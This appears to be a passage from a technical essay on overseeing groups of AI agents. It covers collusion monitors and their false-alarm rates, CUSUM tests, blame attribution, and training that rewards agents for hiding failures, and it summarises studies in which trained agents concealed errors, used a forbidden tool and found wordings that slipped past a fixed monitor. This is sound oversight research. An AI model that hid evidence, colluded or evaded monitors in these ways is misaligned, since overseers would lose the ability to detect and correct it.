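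The firm would have to trust the scores it receives, and a supplier whose agent is under suspicion has little reason to let its provider send any. Without agent 5's score in the earlier example, the scan statistic's highest value would fall from 2.41 to 2.08, and the monitor would flag only agent 4.

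## Deciding when to act and against which agents

Suppose a company runs 10,000 groups of agents a day, and one of them is colluding. Its monitor catches 45% of colluding groups at a false-alarm rate of 1%, as the best probe for an agent's own decision did in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* Each day, the monitor flags about 100 of the 9,999 honest groups and has a 45% chance of flagging the colluding one, so fewer than 1 alarm in 200 is real.

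### Why most alarms are false

The share of alarms that are real depends on the base rate, which is how common collusion is. An alarm from this monitor multiplies the odds of collusion by 0.45/0.01 = 45. That is strong evidence, but at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 it only raises the odds from 1:9,999 to about 1:222.

| False-alarm rate | Recall | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
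|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 100 | 0.45 | 1 in 223 |
| 0.1% | 45% | 10 | 0.45 | 1 in 23 |
| 0.1% | 24% | 10 | 0.24 | 1 in 43 |

The middle row is hypothetical, because a stricter threshold also misses more collusion. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the same probe caught only 24% of attempts. That false-alarm rate is itself uncertain, because it represents only four of the 3,894 honest discussions in the test. The true rate could easily be twice as high.

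For half of the alarms to be real at 45% recall, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 22,000. To show that a monitor is this accurate, an overseer would have to test it on about 67,000 honest discussions without a false alarm, and few overseers have that many.

If 100 of the 10,000 groups were colluding, the original monitor would produce 45 real alarms and 99 false ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be real. The company therefore needs an estimate of how common collusion is, which it could get by thoroughly reviewing randomly chosen groups. Even if it reviews 300 and finds no collusion, up to 1% of groups could still be colluding.

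### Testing every pair

The number of false alarms grows much faster when the overseer looks for pairs of colluding agents. A system with 1,200 agents contains 719,400 pairs (1,200 × 1,199 / 2). Testing each pair once would produce about 7,200 false alarms at a false-positive rate of 1%, and about 720 at 0.1%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. If the overseer accepts a 5% chance of any false alarm among all the pairs, each test may have a false-alarm rate of at most 0.05/719,400, or about 1 in 14 million. Tests can still meet this strict threshold if the evidence builds up quickly. In the example of the coordinated coin flips, five rounds are enough to test one pair at the 5% level, and 24 are enough to test all 719,400.

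An overseer who only wants a useful list of suspects can tolerate more false alarms. A coalition of 20 agents contains 190 colluding pairs. If the monitor finds all of them and the overseer accepts another 190 innocent pairs on the list, each test can have a false-alarm rate of about 0.026%. Statisticians call the share of false entries on such a list the false discovery rate.

False alarms tend to cluster. Each agent belongs to 1,199 pairs, so one honest agent with an unusual way of arguing can trigger alarms in dozens of them. Before treating such a cluster as a large coalition, the overseer should check whether the alarms all depend on the same agent. The overseer can also reduce the number of false alarms by testing only pairs that share a private channel. If each agent has a private channel with four others, there are only 2,400 such pairs, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% gives two or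 three false alarms.

### Adding up evidence over many rounds

If the overseer can afford to wait, it can combine weak signs from many rounds. The statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, in 1954 to detect when a process that used to run normally has changed. After each round, the monitor updates a running total:

$$S_t=\max\left(0,\; S_{t-1}+\ln\frac{P(x_t\mid\text{collusion})}{P(x_t\mid\text{no collusion})}\right).$$

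Here $x_t$ is what the monitor observes in round $t$. The logarithm is positive if the observation is more likely under collusion and negative otherwise. The total never falls below zero, so a long honest history can't offset later evidence of collusion. The monitor raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold $h$.

In the earlier example, agents 4 and 5 raise the same objection in 30% of rounds if they are coordinating and 5% if they aren't. A round with the objection adds ln 6 ≈ 1.79, and a round without it subtracts about 0.31. An honest pair's total tends to fall back to zero. Once a pair is coordinating, each round adds on average

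$$D=0.30\ln\frac{0.30}{0.05}+0.70\ln\frac{0.70}{0.95}\approx 0.324.$$

This average is the information per round. If the overseer sets $h = \ln 10{,}000 \approx 9.21$, an honest pair will cause a false alarm at most once per 10,000 rounds on average. The time from the start of coordination to the alarm is then roughly

$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{\ln(\text{rounds between false alarms})}{\text{information per round}}=\frac{9.21}{0.324}\approx 28 \text{ rounds}.$$

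If the monitor sees a random half of the rounds, it collects information half as fast, and the delay doubles to about 57 rounds. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds much less delay, only about seven rounds when every round is visible, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms.

The firm's discussions last four rounds. Even if the objection appears in all four, the total reaches only 7.2, which is too low to raise an alarm within a single purchase. If the firm carries the total over from one purchase to the next, the 28-round delay spans seven purchases, or three and a half years at two purchases a year. But a limit of one false alarm per 10,000 rounds is far too strict for this firm, which would need 1,250 years to hold 10,000 rounds. If it accepts one false alarm per 100 rounds, or about one every 12 years, the delay falls to 14 rounds. The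 threshold is then 4.6, and the sequence from the earlier example (sign, none, sign, sign) passes it in the fourth round with a total of 5.1.

As with Bayesian updating, the test goes wrong if the agents choose which rounds to hide. In the earlier example of a colluding pair that hides 80% of the rounds with the objection, the total in a test that skips gaps drifts down by about 0.10 per round on average, so it will usually stay near zero. If the overseer knows how often honest and colluding pairs leave gaps and counts each gap as evidence, the delay is about 51 rounds.

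### Telling collusion from cooperation

Honest agents that work closely together also raise the same objections as each other. If an honest pair does this in more than about 15% of rounds, its running total also rises over time, and the test will eventually flag the pair. The pairs most at risk are those that share information well, which is what the firm uses several agents for.

The overseer can protect close colleagues from false accusations by comparing colluders with them instead of with average agents. If close colleagues raise the same objection in 20% of rounds, the information per round drops from 0.324 to 0.028. With false alarms held to one per 10,000 rounds, detection then takes about 327 rounds. The overseer has to accept either many false accusations against close colleagues or a very slow alarm.

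The overseer gets a better trade-off by watching for a sign that honest cooperation rarely produces, even if colluders also show it less often. For example, the firm could count claims about suppliers that contradict the written offers. If these appear in 10% of collusive rounds and 0.5% of honest rounds, no matter how closely the honest agents cooperate, the delay is about 44 rounds. Banning private channels would also remove much of the problem, but it would stop agents 4 and 5 from using theirs for honest work.

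Some stages of collusion may produce too little evidence to accumulate. Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Else Is In?* that monitors with access to the full public conversation still missed many first contacts between colluders.

### Blame when only the joint result is visible

An overseer can know that something has gone wrong in a group without knowing who caused it. Bengt Holmström studied this problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). In his model, each member of a team chooses how hard to work and bears the burden of that work, but others can observe only the team's joint output. The members share that output.

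Holmström proved that no way of dividing the output makes everyone work as hard as would be best for the team. Let $x$ be the output and $s_i(x)$ the share of member $i$. A member will make the right effort only if it receives the full value of any extra output it produces, so $s_i'(x)=1$ for every member. But the shares add up to the output, so their derivatives add up to 1:

$$\sum_i s_i(x)=x \;\Rightarrow\; \sum_i s_i'(x)=1.$$

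With two or more members, the two conditions can't both hold. Suppose five people share the output equally, and an effort that costs one of them €60 would add €100 to it. That person would receive only €20 of the €100 and so would not make the effort, although the team as a whole would gain €40.

Holmström's solution discourages slacking without anyone having to identify the slacker. An outsider pays the whole team if the output reaches a target and keeps the money otherwise, so anyone whose slacking makes the team miss the target also loses their own pay. An overseer can similarly reject a group's whole result and have it redone. This incentive is less certain to work on language-model agents, because rejection affects their future behaviour only if their training or instructions lead them to avoid it. Rejection also punishes honest members for what others did.

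An overseer can sometimes tell from the result which agent was responsible. In *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (1994), Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin studied repeated games in which the players see only a noisy public signal of one another's actions. They introduced a condition, pairwise identifiability, which requires one player's deviations to change the signal differently from another's.

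For example, agent 1 compares prices and agent 2 specifications. The firm later classifies each purchase as good, overpriced or wrong for its needs.

| Who deviates | Good | Overpriced | Wrong specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Agent 1 | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Agent 2 | 60% | 5% | 35% |

Pairwise identifiability holds here because a run of overpriced purchases points to agent 1 and a run of wrong specifications points to agent 2. The condition fails if the firm records only whether each purchase was good or bad, because either agent's deviation then produces the same record of 60% good and 40% bad. More purchases would show the firm that an agent is deviating, but not which one.

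Different percentages would not rescue the two-way record. Suppose agent 2's deviation makes 50% of purchases bad and agent 1's makes 40% bad. Agent 2 could then deviate in three quarters of purchases, which also makes 40% bad. The formal condition covers such mixtures. Let $\Pi_i$ be a table with one row for each action agent $i$ could take, listing the probability of each observation if everyone else behaves as intended. Agents $i$ and $j$ are pairwise identifiable if

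$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix}\Pi_i\\ \Pi_j\end{pmatrix}=\operatorname{rank}\Pi_i+\operatorname{rank}\Pi_j-1.$$

The rank of a table is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others. The condition subtracts 1 because both tables contain the intended behaviour. With three outcomes, the combined table has rank 3 and each separate table has rank 2, so the condition holds (3 = 2 + 2 − 1). With two outcomes, the combined rank is at most 2, so the condition fails.

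Even when the condition holds, one overpriced purchase is weak evidence. If at most one agent is deviating and each has a 5% prior chance of being the deviator, one overpriced purchase raises the probability that agent 1 is the deviator to 27%, and a second raises it to 72%.

Coalitions are harder to handle because pairwise identifiability covers deviations by one agent at a time. If agents 4 and 5 feed agent 1 false prices, the purchase will be overpriced and the firm will blame agent 1 if it relies on the table. The firm could avoid this mistake by recording what each agent received as well as what it concluded.

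### Finding the responsible agent in a failed run

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models can assign blame when a group of agents fails at a task. It uses Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each run, three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step where a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. The labelling took them 84 hours in total, and each expert was at first unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels.

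GPT-4o identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole log at once. It identified the right step more often when it read one step at a time, but still in only 14.2% of cases. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, it almost never identified the right step.

Who&When records what the agents wrote but omits the exact instructions and messages each one received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that this omission prevents developers from reliably assigning blame in at least 21% of Who&When cases. They collected 220 new failures with complete logs and a rerunnable copy of each system, then removed parts of the logs to measure the effect.

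The best step-level results on Who&When in 2026 come from methods that trace how an error spreads. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) start from the step where the failure becomes visible and work backwards through the information that step relied on. They also look for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. A language model then judges which of up to four candidate steps, if corrected, would have prevented the failure.

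| Test | Correct answer to the task provided | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best method for each column | In half of the tests | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, agents' outputs only | Yes | 54% | 17% |
| The same failures, full logs | Yes | 66% | 30% |
| The same failures, full logs and new runs | Yes | 67% | 33% |
| Liao and colleagues, 58 longer runs | No | 74% | 33% |
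| Liao and colleagues, 126 shorter runs | No | 67% | 50% |

The middle rows are the best evidence on partial views, because only the available information changes between them. Full logs added 12 points for agents and 13 for steps. Rerunning the system added only 3 points for steps and almost nothing for agents. An overseer who can't do both should therefore probably log agents' inputs rather than rerun the system. Full logs without the correct answer gave 59% for agents and 26% for steps, so it also helps to know what should have happened.

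The ranking of the methods is less certain. On the 58 longer runs, Liao and colleagues' method correctly identified the step in two more runs than the next best method. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) traces handoffs between agents back from the final result and shows a model only the connected steps in detail. It reports the highest step accuracy in its own comparison, leading by about 2 to 3 points in the main tests. But that comparison left out Liao and colleagues' method, and on Who&When it gave the model the correct answers, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly.

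Much higher scores on other benchmarks can be misleading. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failures, each made by planting an error in a successful run. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that in two of the benchmark's systems, a simple classifier could identify 95% to 100% of the faulty steps from each step's reasoning alone. In one system, the reasoning stopped right after the planted error. Models trained on those labels found nearly every error, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps. On another benchmark, a word-based classifier found 66% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of planted errors and 55% of natural ones.

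An overseer looking for a coalition has to identify several agents at once, which is harder than identifying one. In the Aegis benchmark, a model must name the exact set of faulty agents in a conversation, and GPT-4.1 did so 21% of the time. With partial credit, it scored about the same as a rule that blames every agent.

Which agent is to blame also depends on the definition. Suppose agent 5 misreads B's warranty, as in the earlier example, and agent 3, whose job is to check contracts, doesn't catch the mistake. Under Who&When's definition, agent 5 is to blame, because correcting the misreading would have prevented the failure. Chen and colleagues would blame agent 3, because they look for the point where failure became inevitable, and the group could still have recovered until agent 3 missed the mistake. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps several experts'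 labels for each failure because experts can reasonably disagree about such cases.

When agents collude, there may be no decisive step. If agents 4 and 5 both argue for B, and either one alone would have persuaded agent 2, correcting one doesn't change the outcome because the other still persuades agent 2. A test that corrects one step and lets the run continue would therefore clear both. The overseer would have to correct both agents together, so it would already need to suspect the pair.

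These methods are more reliable across many failures than for a single one. On the longer runs in Who&When, all three original methods identified which agent was most often responsible, although they were often wrong about individual runs. The firm could use results from many runs to decide which agent's instructions to improve, but it shouldn't remove an agent because of one result.

### Responses that need less certainty

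How sure the overseer needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Suppose a response costs $c$ if the agents are innocent and saves a net amount $s$ if they are colluding. With a belief $b$ that they are colluding, the response is better than doing nothing if $b\,s>(1-b)\,c$, or

$$b>\frac{c}{c+s}.$$

The overseer also has to compare each response with milder ones. The figures below are invented for the firm.

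| Response | Cost if innocent | Net saving if colluding | Better than doing nothing above | Better than the row above it above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a stronger monitor | €5 | €1,000 | 0.5% | – |
| Have a person review the purchase | €50 | €3,000 | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Pause the purchase | €400 | €3,600 | 10% | 37% |
| Replace agents 4 and 5 | €4,000 | €6,000 | 40% | 60% |

A pause is the best choice only when the overseer's belief is above 37%, because human review is less burdensome and prevents most of the same loss. If the only alternative were to do nothing, a belief of 15% would justify a pause.

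The earlier beliefs about agents 4 and 5 lead to different responses. After the four observed rounds, the belief was 62% if the pair never changes its behaviour, which justifies replacing both agents. It was 47% if the pair can change, which justifies a pause, and 17.5% if honest pairs raise the same objection twice as often as assumed, which justifies a review. An overseer who doesn't know which assumption is right should start with the review, because wrongly replacing two good agents would be a far worse mistake.

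With these costs, an alarm from the monitor at the company with 10,000 groups would not justify even the cheapest response, since only 0.45% of alarms are real. The company could make that response cheaper or use a stricter threshold. It could also have a second monitor check flagged groups more closely, which can help a great deal if the second monitor makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the second monitor catches 80% of the colluding groups that the first one flags and falsely flags 5% of the honest ones. False alarms then fall from 100 a day to 5, and about 1 in 15 of the remaining alarms is real, although overall recall drops from 45% to 36%. If both monitors run the same model and read the same text, they may well raise the same false alarms, in which case the second adds little.

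Human review limits how many alarms the company can handle. The experts who labelled Who&When needed an average of 27 minutes per run. At that speed, 100 alarms a day would take about 45 hours of work, and the 5 that remain after the second check would take a little over 2 hours. Reviewers can save time if the monitor gives them a short list of likely steps, and *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) develops methods that return such a list instead of a single guess.

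A pause prevents harm while the overseer gathers evidence, and it doesn't require anyone to decide which agent is guilty. It works best when the action is hard to reverse and a delay does little harm, as with signing a contract for computers that the firm doesn't need until next month. It works badly when the work is urgent, because a few false alarms could do more harm than the collusion. Pausing only the suspected agents is less disruptive, but it requires the overseer to work out which agents are responsible.

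During the pause, the firm could rerun the discussion with fresh copies of its agents and no private channel. If the copies choose A, the firm can buy from A without first showing that agents 4 and 5 colluded. It should still record the cause as unknown. *CARE* (2026), which describes a process for improving customer-service agents, uses a "multi-cause or unknown" label for failures whose cause it can't isolate, so that the agents don't learn from a wrong diagnosis.

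## When agents are rewarded for what the overseer sees

So far, the firm has used its partial view only to watch its agents, but it could also use it to train them. Suppose a reviewer reads the shared channel after each purchase and rates the discussion, and the firm trains the agents to earn higher ratings. The rating falls if agent 4 admits in the shared channel that it lost a supplier's quote, but stays high if it tells only agent 5 in the private channel. Training on these ratings rewards agent 4 for keeping bad news out of view, even if nobody intended that and the agent had no such habit before.

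### Observed return and true return

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models. An evaluator picks the better attempt at a task from each of many pairs. The training software infers a score for every attempt from these choices, then trains the agent to score highly.

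Let $s$ be everything that happened in an attempt, and $G(s)$ its true return, which measures how good the attempt was by the evaluator's own standards. The evaluator sees only $O(s)$ and has a belief $B(s'\mid O(s))$ about which histories $s'$ could lie behind it. The observed return is the average true return under that belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B(s'\mid O(s))\,G(s').$$

The larger the difference in observed return between two attempts, the more reliably the evaluator picks the one that looks better. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator sees everything, so with enough comparisons the method learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ (up to a constant) instead of $G$, and trains the agent to maximise $G_{\text{obs}}$.

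The evaluator can err in either direction. The overestimation error $E^+$ and the underestimation error $E^-$ of a history are

$$E^+(s)=\max(0,\,G_{\text{obs}}(s)-G(s)),\qquad E^-(s)=\max(0,\,G(s)-G_{\text{obs}}(s)).$$

A policy $\pi$ is an agent's rule for choosing actions. Write $J(\pi)$ for its average true return, $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ for its average observed return, and $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$ for its average errors. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy:

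- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher $\bar E^+$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the reference. It looks better, and the evaluator overestimates it more.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower $\bar E^-$ and a lower $J$ than the reference. The evaluator underestimates it less, but the work is worse.

They compare overjustification to a PhD student spending the whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, which leaves no time to plan the next week. Neither definition mentions the agent's intentions, so an overseer can test for both failures without knowing them.

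### When training must produce one of these failures

Let $\pi^*$ be a policy with the highest true return and $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ one with the highest observed return. Lang and colleagues prove that if neither policy has the highest return on both measures, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to $\pi^*$.

The proof is short. For every history, $E^+-E^-=G_{\text{obs}}-G$, so for every policy

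$$\bar E^+(\pi)-\bar E^-(\pi)=J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi).$$

Since $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ looks better than $\pi^*$ but is worse, the right-hand side is larger for $\pi_{\text{obs}}$. Subtracting the equation for $\pi^*$ from the one for $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ gives

$$\left[\bar E^+(\pi_{\text{obs}})-\bar E^+(\pi^*)\right]+\left[\bar E^-(\pi^*)-\bar E^-(\pi_{\text{obs}})\right]>0.$$

At least one bracket must be positive. If it is the first, the policy shows deceptive inflation, and if it is the second, overjustification.

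The theorem assumes that the same state always produces the same observation, that the agent sees the full state, and that training has unlimited comparisons and finds the best-scoring policy. It also assumes that the evaluator's choices fit the model above, an assumption Lang and colleagues consider optimistic. Real training may stop well short of the best-scoring policy, so the theorem shows which behavior the incentive favors but not how far a particular agent will go.

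The problem would disappear if the evaluator knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly. The evaluator would then know how often the agent hides failures and mark down its clean-looking logs by the right amount on average, so $J_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $J$. But the policy keeps changing during training, and evaluators rarely know it this well.

### A hidden installation error

In the main example from Lang and colleagues, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips. The driver is worth 1 point, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, which subtracts one more point if the installation fails. The total is 1 if the agent stops after the driver, 11 if CUDA works, −4 if it fails visibly and −5 if it fails with the error hidden.

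The evaluator reads only the log. If the log mentions the driver but not CUDA, the agent may have stopped or hidden a failure. If stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure −5, an evaluator who considers them equally likely values the log at (1 − 5)/2 = −2. A hidden failure therefore looks better than a visible one, although it is worse.

| After installing the driver, the agent | True return, case 1 | Observed return, case 1 | True return, case 2 | Observed return, case 2 |
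|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA with errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In case 1, CUDA installs successfully half the time. The best policy is to attempt the installation with errors visible, but the overseer rates hiding them more highly, so training selects hiding, which is called deceptive inflation. The overseer overestimates each hidden failure by 3 points, and since half of the attempts fail, the average overestimation is 1.5 points.

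A more suspicious evaluator can prevent hiding. In case 1, training stops favoring hiding once the evaluator thinks that more than five in six silent logs conceal a failure. But suspicion also makes honest silence look bad. In case 2, installing CUDA succeeds only one time in ten, and the evaluator thinks that 90% of silent logs conceal a failure. The agent should stop after installing the driver, but training leads to overjustification. It selects a visible attempt to install CUDA, which will probably fail, because the attempt proves that the agent isn't hiding anything.

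If CUDA can succeed but does so less than a third of the time, this training won't select the right policy, however suspicious the overseer is. A failed hidden attempt looks exactly like stopping, and a successful one looks much better, so hidden attempts always score higher on average than stopping.

### Modelling the evaluator's blind spots

Suppose the training software knows exactly what the evaluator sees and believes. It can then interpret a preference for a silent log as a preference for what the evaluator thought had happened. Lang and colleagues ask whether this is enough to recover the true return, and find that it sometimes is. With unlimited comparisons, the software can narrow the candidates down to

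$$\tilde G=G+G'+c,\qquad G'\in\ker\mathbf B\cap\operatorname{im}\boldsymbol\Gamma.$$

The constant $c$ doesn't affect which policy is best. The kernel $\ker\mathbf B$ contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under the evaluator's belief, whatever the evaluator observes. The image $\operatorname{im}\boldsymbol\Gamma$ contains every set of returns that comes from summing rewards for individual states. If only $G'=0$ belongs to both, feedback determines the true objective. Otherwise, some ambiguity remains however many comparisons the evaluator makes.

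In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Both kinds of success are actually worth 11. Suppose the evaluator considers them equally likely after seeing a success. If one were worth 111 and the other −89, the average would still be 11 and the evaluator's comparisons would be the same. Software that learns from those comparisons could therefore assign 111 to success with errors suppressed, which would train the agent to suppress them, even if the software had a perfect model of the evaluator.

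In a second example, an agent installs Python and then may install NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation leaves no message by default, so it looks the same as stopping after Python. Feedback does determine the true return here, because the software can work out the value of stopping from other histories that the evaluator recognises, then calculate the value of a silent success from the evaluator's average over the two explanations. For example, if stopping is worth 1 and the evaluator values a silent log at 3.5, considering both explanations equally likely, a silent success must be worth 6.

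Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated evaluator in four settings where standard RLHF chose a worse policy. Modelling the evaluator's view led to the best policy in three of them, though they attribute one of the three to luck because ambiguity remained. They also prove that without ambiguity, a small error in the assumed belief causes only a small error in the inferred return. If ambiguity remains, choosing the wrong candidate can be worse than ignoring the blind spots.

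For a real task, nobody could write down an evaluator's probability for every possible history. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand grasped a ball. In an early experiment it cites, evaluators watching a video thought that a simulated hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. Software designed to account for this mistake could credit grasping and not the hand's actual position.

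Feedback on an observation $o$ is then a weighted sum, where $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ is how strongly the evaluator believes feature $\omega$ is present and $R(\omega)$ is how much they value it:

$$G_{\mathcal O}(o)=\sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\,R(\omega).$$

Suppose the firm's reviewer values both a low price and a fair comparison of suppliers. If every discussion leaves the reviewer as confident of one as of the other, the ratings reveal only the combined value of the two. If some discussions convince the reviewer of a low price but not of a fair comparison, the ratings can show how much the reviewer values each. Lang and Forré prove more generally that this ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs across all observations span the combinations of features that can occur.

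The model of the evaluator can use different features from the evaluator's, as long as it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. Lang and Forré call this covering. They propose building such a model from the internal states of a highly capable AI model, plus an adapted copy that misses whatever the human would miss. They describe this last requirement as the most speculative part of the proposal, and they haven't tested it.

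### Assistants that hide information to help

An agent may hide information even when its goals are exactly the same as the human's. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies such an assistant, which has to learn the human's preferences. An action interferes with observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but would give the human strictly more information.

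An assistant that benefits when the human makes a good decision often has good reason to reveal errors. In one example, a software installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment that gains 1 point if the software is installed and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment loses half a point on average, so the human skips it and gets 0. If the assistant switches logging on, the human runs the experiment only after a successful installation and gains half a point on average. Unlike the agent trained with RLHF, this assistant has no reason to make a failure look better.

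But Emmons and colleagues also find situations where the assistant should interfere, such as when it knows something that it can't tell the human. For example, the human may be choosing from a list of software versions when only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the rest of the system. The assistant can help by removing the incompatible ones. If the human knows that the assistant follows this rule, the shortened list is more informative than the full one.

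The assistant might also disguise a choice between two similar machines as a choice between two very different ones, to learn which kind the human prefers. Or it might simplify information for someone who makes mistakes. Suppose one of two options is worth 0 points and the other is worth 1 or 7 points with equal probability. A short summary shows which is better, and a long manual also shows by how much. In the model of human error that Emmons and colleagues use, a person chooses correctly more often when the expected difference is larger. That person averages about 3.93 points with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

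If the human and the assistant can communicate freely in both directions, the assistant no longer needs to hide anything in order to share what it knows or learn the human's preferences. Human error can still make hiding useful, even when neither side has private information. An overseer therefore shouldn't treat every shortened record as evidence of bad intentions, but it also can't let agents decide what to delete, because a helpful omission and a harmful one may look the same. The firm could let agent 3 summarise a contract for the reviewer while keeping the original where agent 3 can't edit it.

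### Training language models under a partial view

The CUDA results come from a tiny simulation, but language models also learn to exploit a partial view. Lang and Forré cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback misled human evaluators with limited time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, trained three small open models to answer questions using a search tool. The agents also had a tool that gave the correct answers, but using it was against the rules. The basic reward depended only on the final answer. The table shows how often the agents used the forbidden tool.

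| Training | Gemma3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Reward for the answer only | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| With a penalty from a fixed monitor | 100% | 99.7% | 37.0% |
| With the new method, but without updating its monitor | 48.0% | 97.3% | 24.8% |
| With the new method in full | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a fixed monitor, use of the forbidden tool first fell and then rose sharply. Li and colleagues explain that agents try many wordings during training, and once a wording gets past the monitor, the reward makes that wording more common. Agents trained only on answers also presented the forbidden tool's results as ordinary search results in 5% to 15% of cases.

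In the new method, a second model, the monitor, reads the agent's whole record, including its tool calls, and quotes evidence of any deception. A fixed verifier checks the claim. The monitor earns a reward for a correct accusation and loses points for a false one or a missed deception, while the agent receives a penalty for verified deception. The monitor and the agent both keep learning, but the monitor learns faster. Agents trained this way answered 38% to 47% of questions correctly without the forbidden tool, compared with 16% to 33% before training.

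The verifier was essential. When Li and colleagues removed a simple check that the monitor's quotations appeared in the record, the verifier accepted about half of the claims it should have rejected, and the agent used the forbidden tool almost every time. The monitor could be weaker than the agent, since a 3-billion-parameter monitor also kept an 8-billion-parameter agent away from the tool.

The evidence is narrower than the paper's summary suggests. Li and colleagues say that reward for task success pushed deception to nearly 100% in all three of their settings, but in their role-playing test it fell from 69% to 31% for the largest model. The new method eliminated use of the forbidden tool, but so did training agents to report their own deception. Agents trained that way answered fewer questions correctly, however, and remained deceptive in the role-playing test. The models tested are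 also far smaller than the leading models of 2026, which may find evasions that the smaller ones could not.

### From one agent to a team

All these results involve one agent and one evaluator, either a human or a monitor. Part of Lang and colleagues' theorem still applies to a team, because the relation between errors and returns depends only on what happened and how it looked to the evaluator. If the firm's five agents together adopt behaviour that looks better than the best behaviour available to them but is actually worse, it must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

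The theorem gives less reason to expect that a team will learn the best-looking behaviour, because it assumes one learner that sees the full state. Each of the firm's agents sees only part of the state and may be learning while the others change, so the agents could settle on behaviour that neither looks best nor is best. The theorem also can't show which agents are responsible, which is already hard to determine when the joint output is the only signal.

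A shared reward could make hiding easier for a team. If all five agents receive the reviewer's rating, they all gain when agent 4 conceals a lost quote. Agent 2 might notice the gap, but reporting it would lower agent 2's reward. A separate reward for verified reports would counter this, as long as the verifier rejects false accusations. Li and colleagues showed that such a reward can work for a dedicated monitor, but they didn't test agents that report on their teammates.

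### Changing what counts toward the reward

The most direct remedy is to base the reward on a wider view. In the CUDA example, an evaluator who could see suppressed errors would value every history correctly, so the agent would have no incentive to hide them. The benefit has to come from what the extra records show. Surprising the agent with a wider view helps little, because training adapts the agent to the extra records once they affect the reward.

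Giving the overseer a wider view deters deception only if the penalty is also large enough. Li and colleagues argue that if task rewards range from 0 to 1, any penalty above 1 removes the gain from deception, but this is true only if the monitor catches every case. If it catches half, the penalty has to exceed 2. An evaluator who sees everything may still misjudge the consequences. *RLHS* (2025) treats this as a separate problem from partial observability, because some effects on people appear only after the interaction ends. The firm's reviewer could read every message and still not know that the computers will break down next year.

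The overseer can also keep some observations out of training and use them only for monitoring. Training then doesn't directly reward agents for evading the monitor that reads those observations, so an alarm remains more informative. The separation is incomplete if the developer discards every version of an agent that sets off the monitor. Suppose 20% of versions hide failures, and the monitor always catches the same 90% of those and never raises a false alarm. After the developer discards the flagged versions, only 2.4% of the remaining ones hide failures. But the monitor catches none of these, so the absence of an alarm is no longer evidence that a remaining version is safe. The developer needs a separate check that wasn't used to select them.

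Keeping observations out of training doesn't remove the incentive to hide things. The firm could train on ratings of the shared channel and monitor the private one separately, but agents 4 and 5 would still earn higher ratings by moving bad news to the private channel. The monitor would have a better chance of finding that news, and the firm would then have to correct the reward.

Full audits of a random sample can do both jobs. Lang and colleagues suggest combining expensive evaluations based on full observations with cheap ones based on partial observations. In case 1 of the CUDA example, suppose the evaluator audits a random share $q$ of attempts and scores those by their true return. A hidden failure then scores $-2(1-q)-5q$ on average and a visible one scores −4, so hiding a failure lowers the score only if the evaluator audits more than two thirds of attempts.

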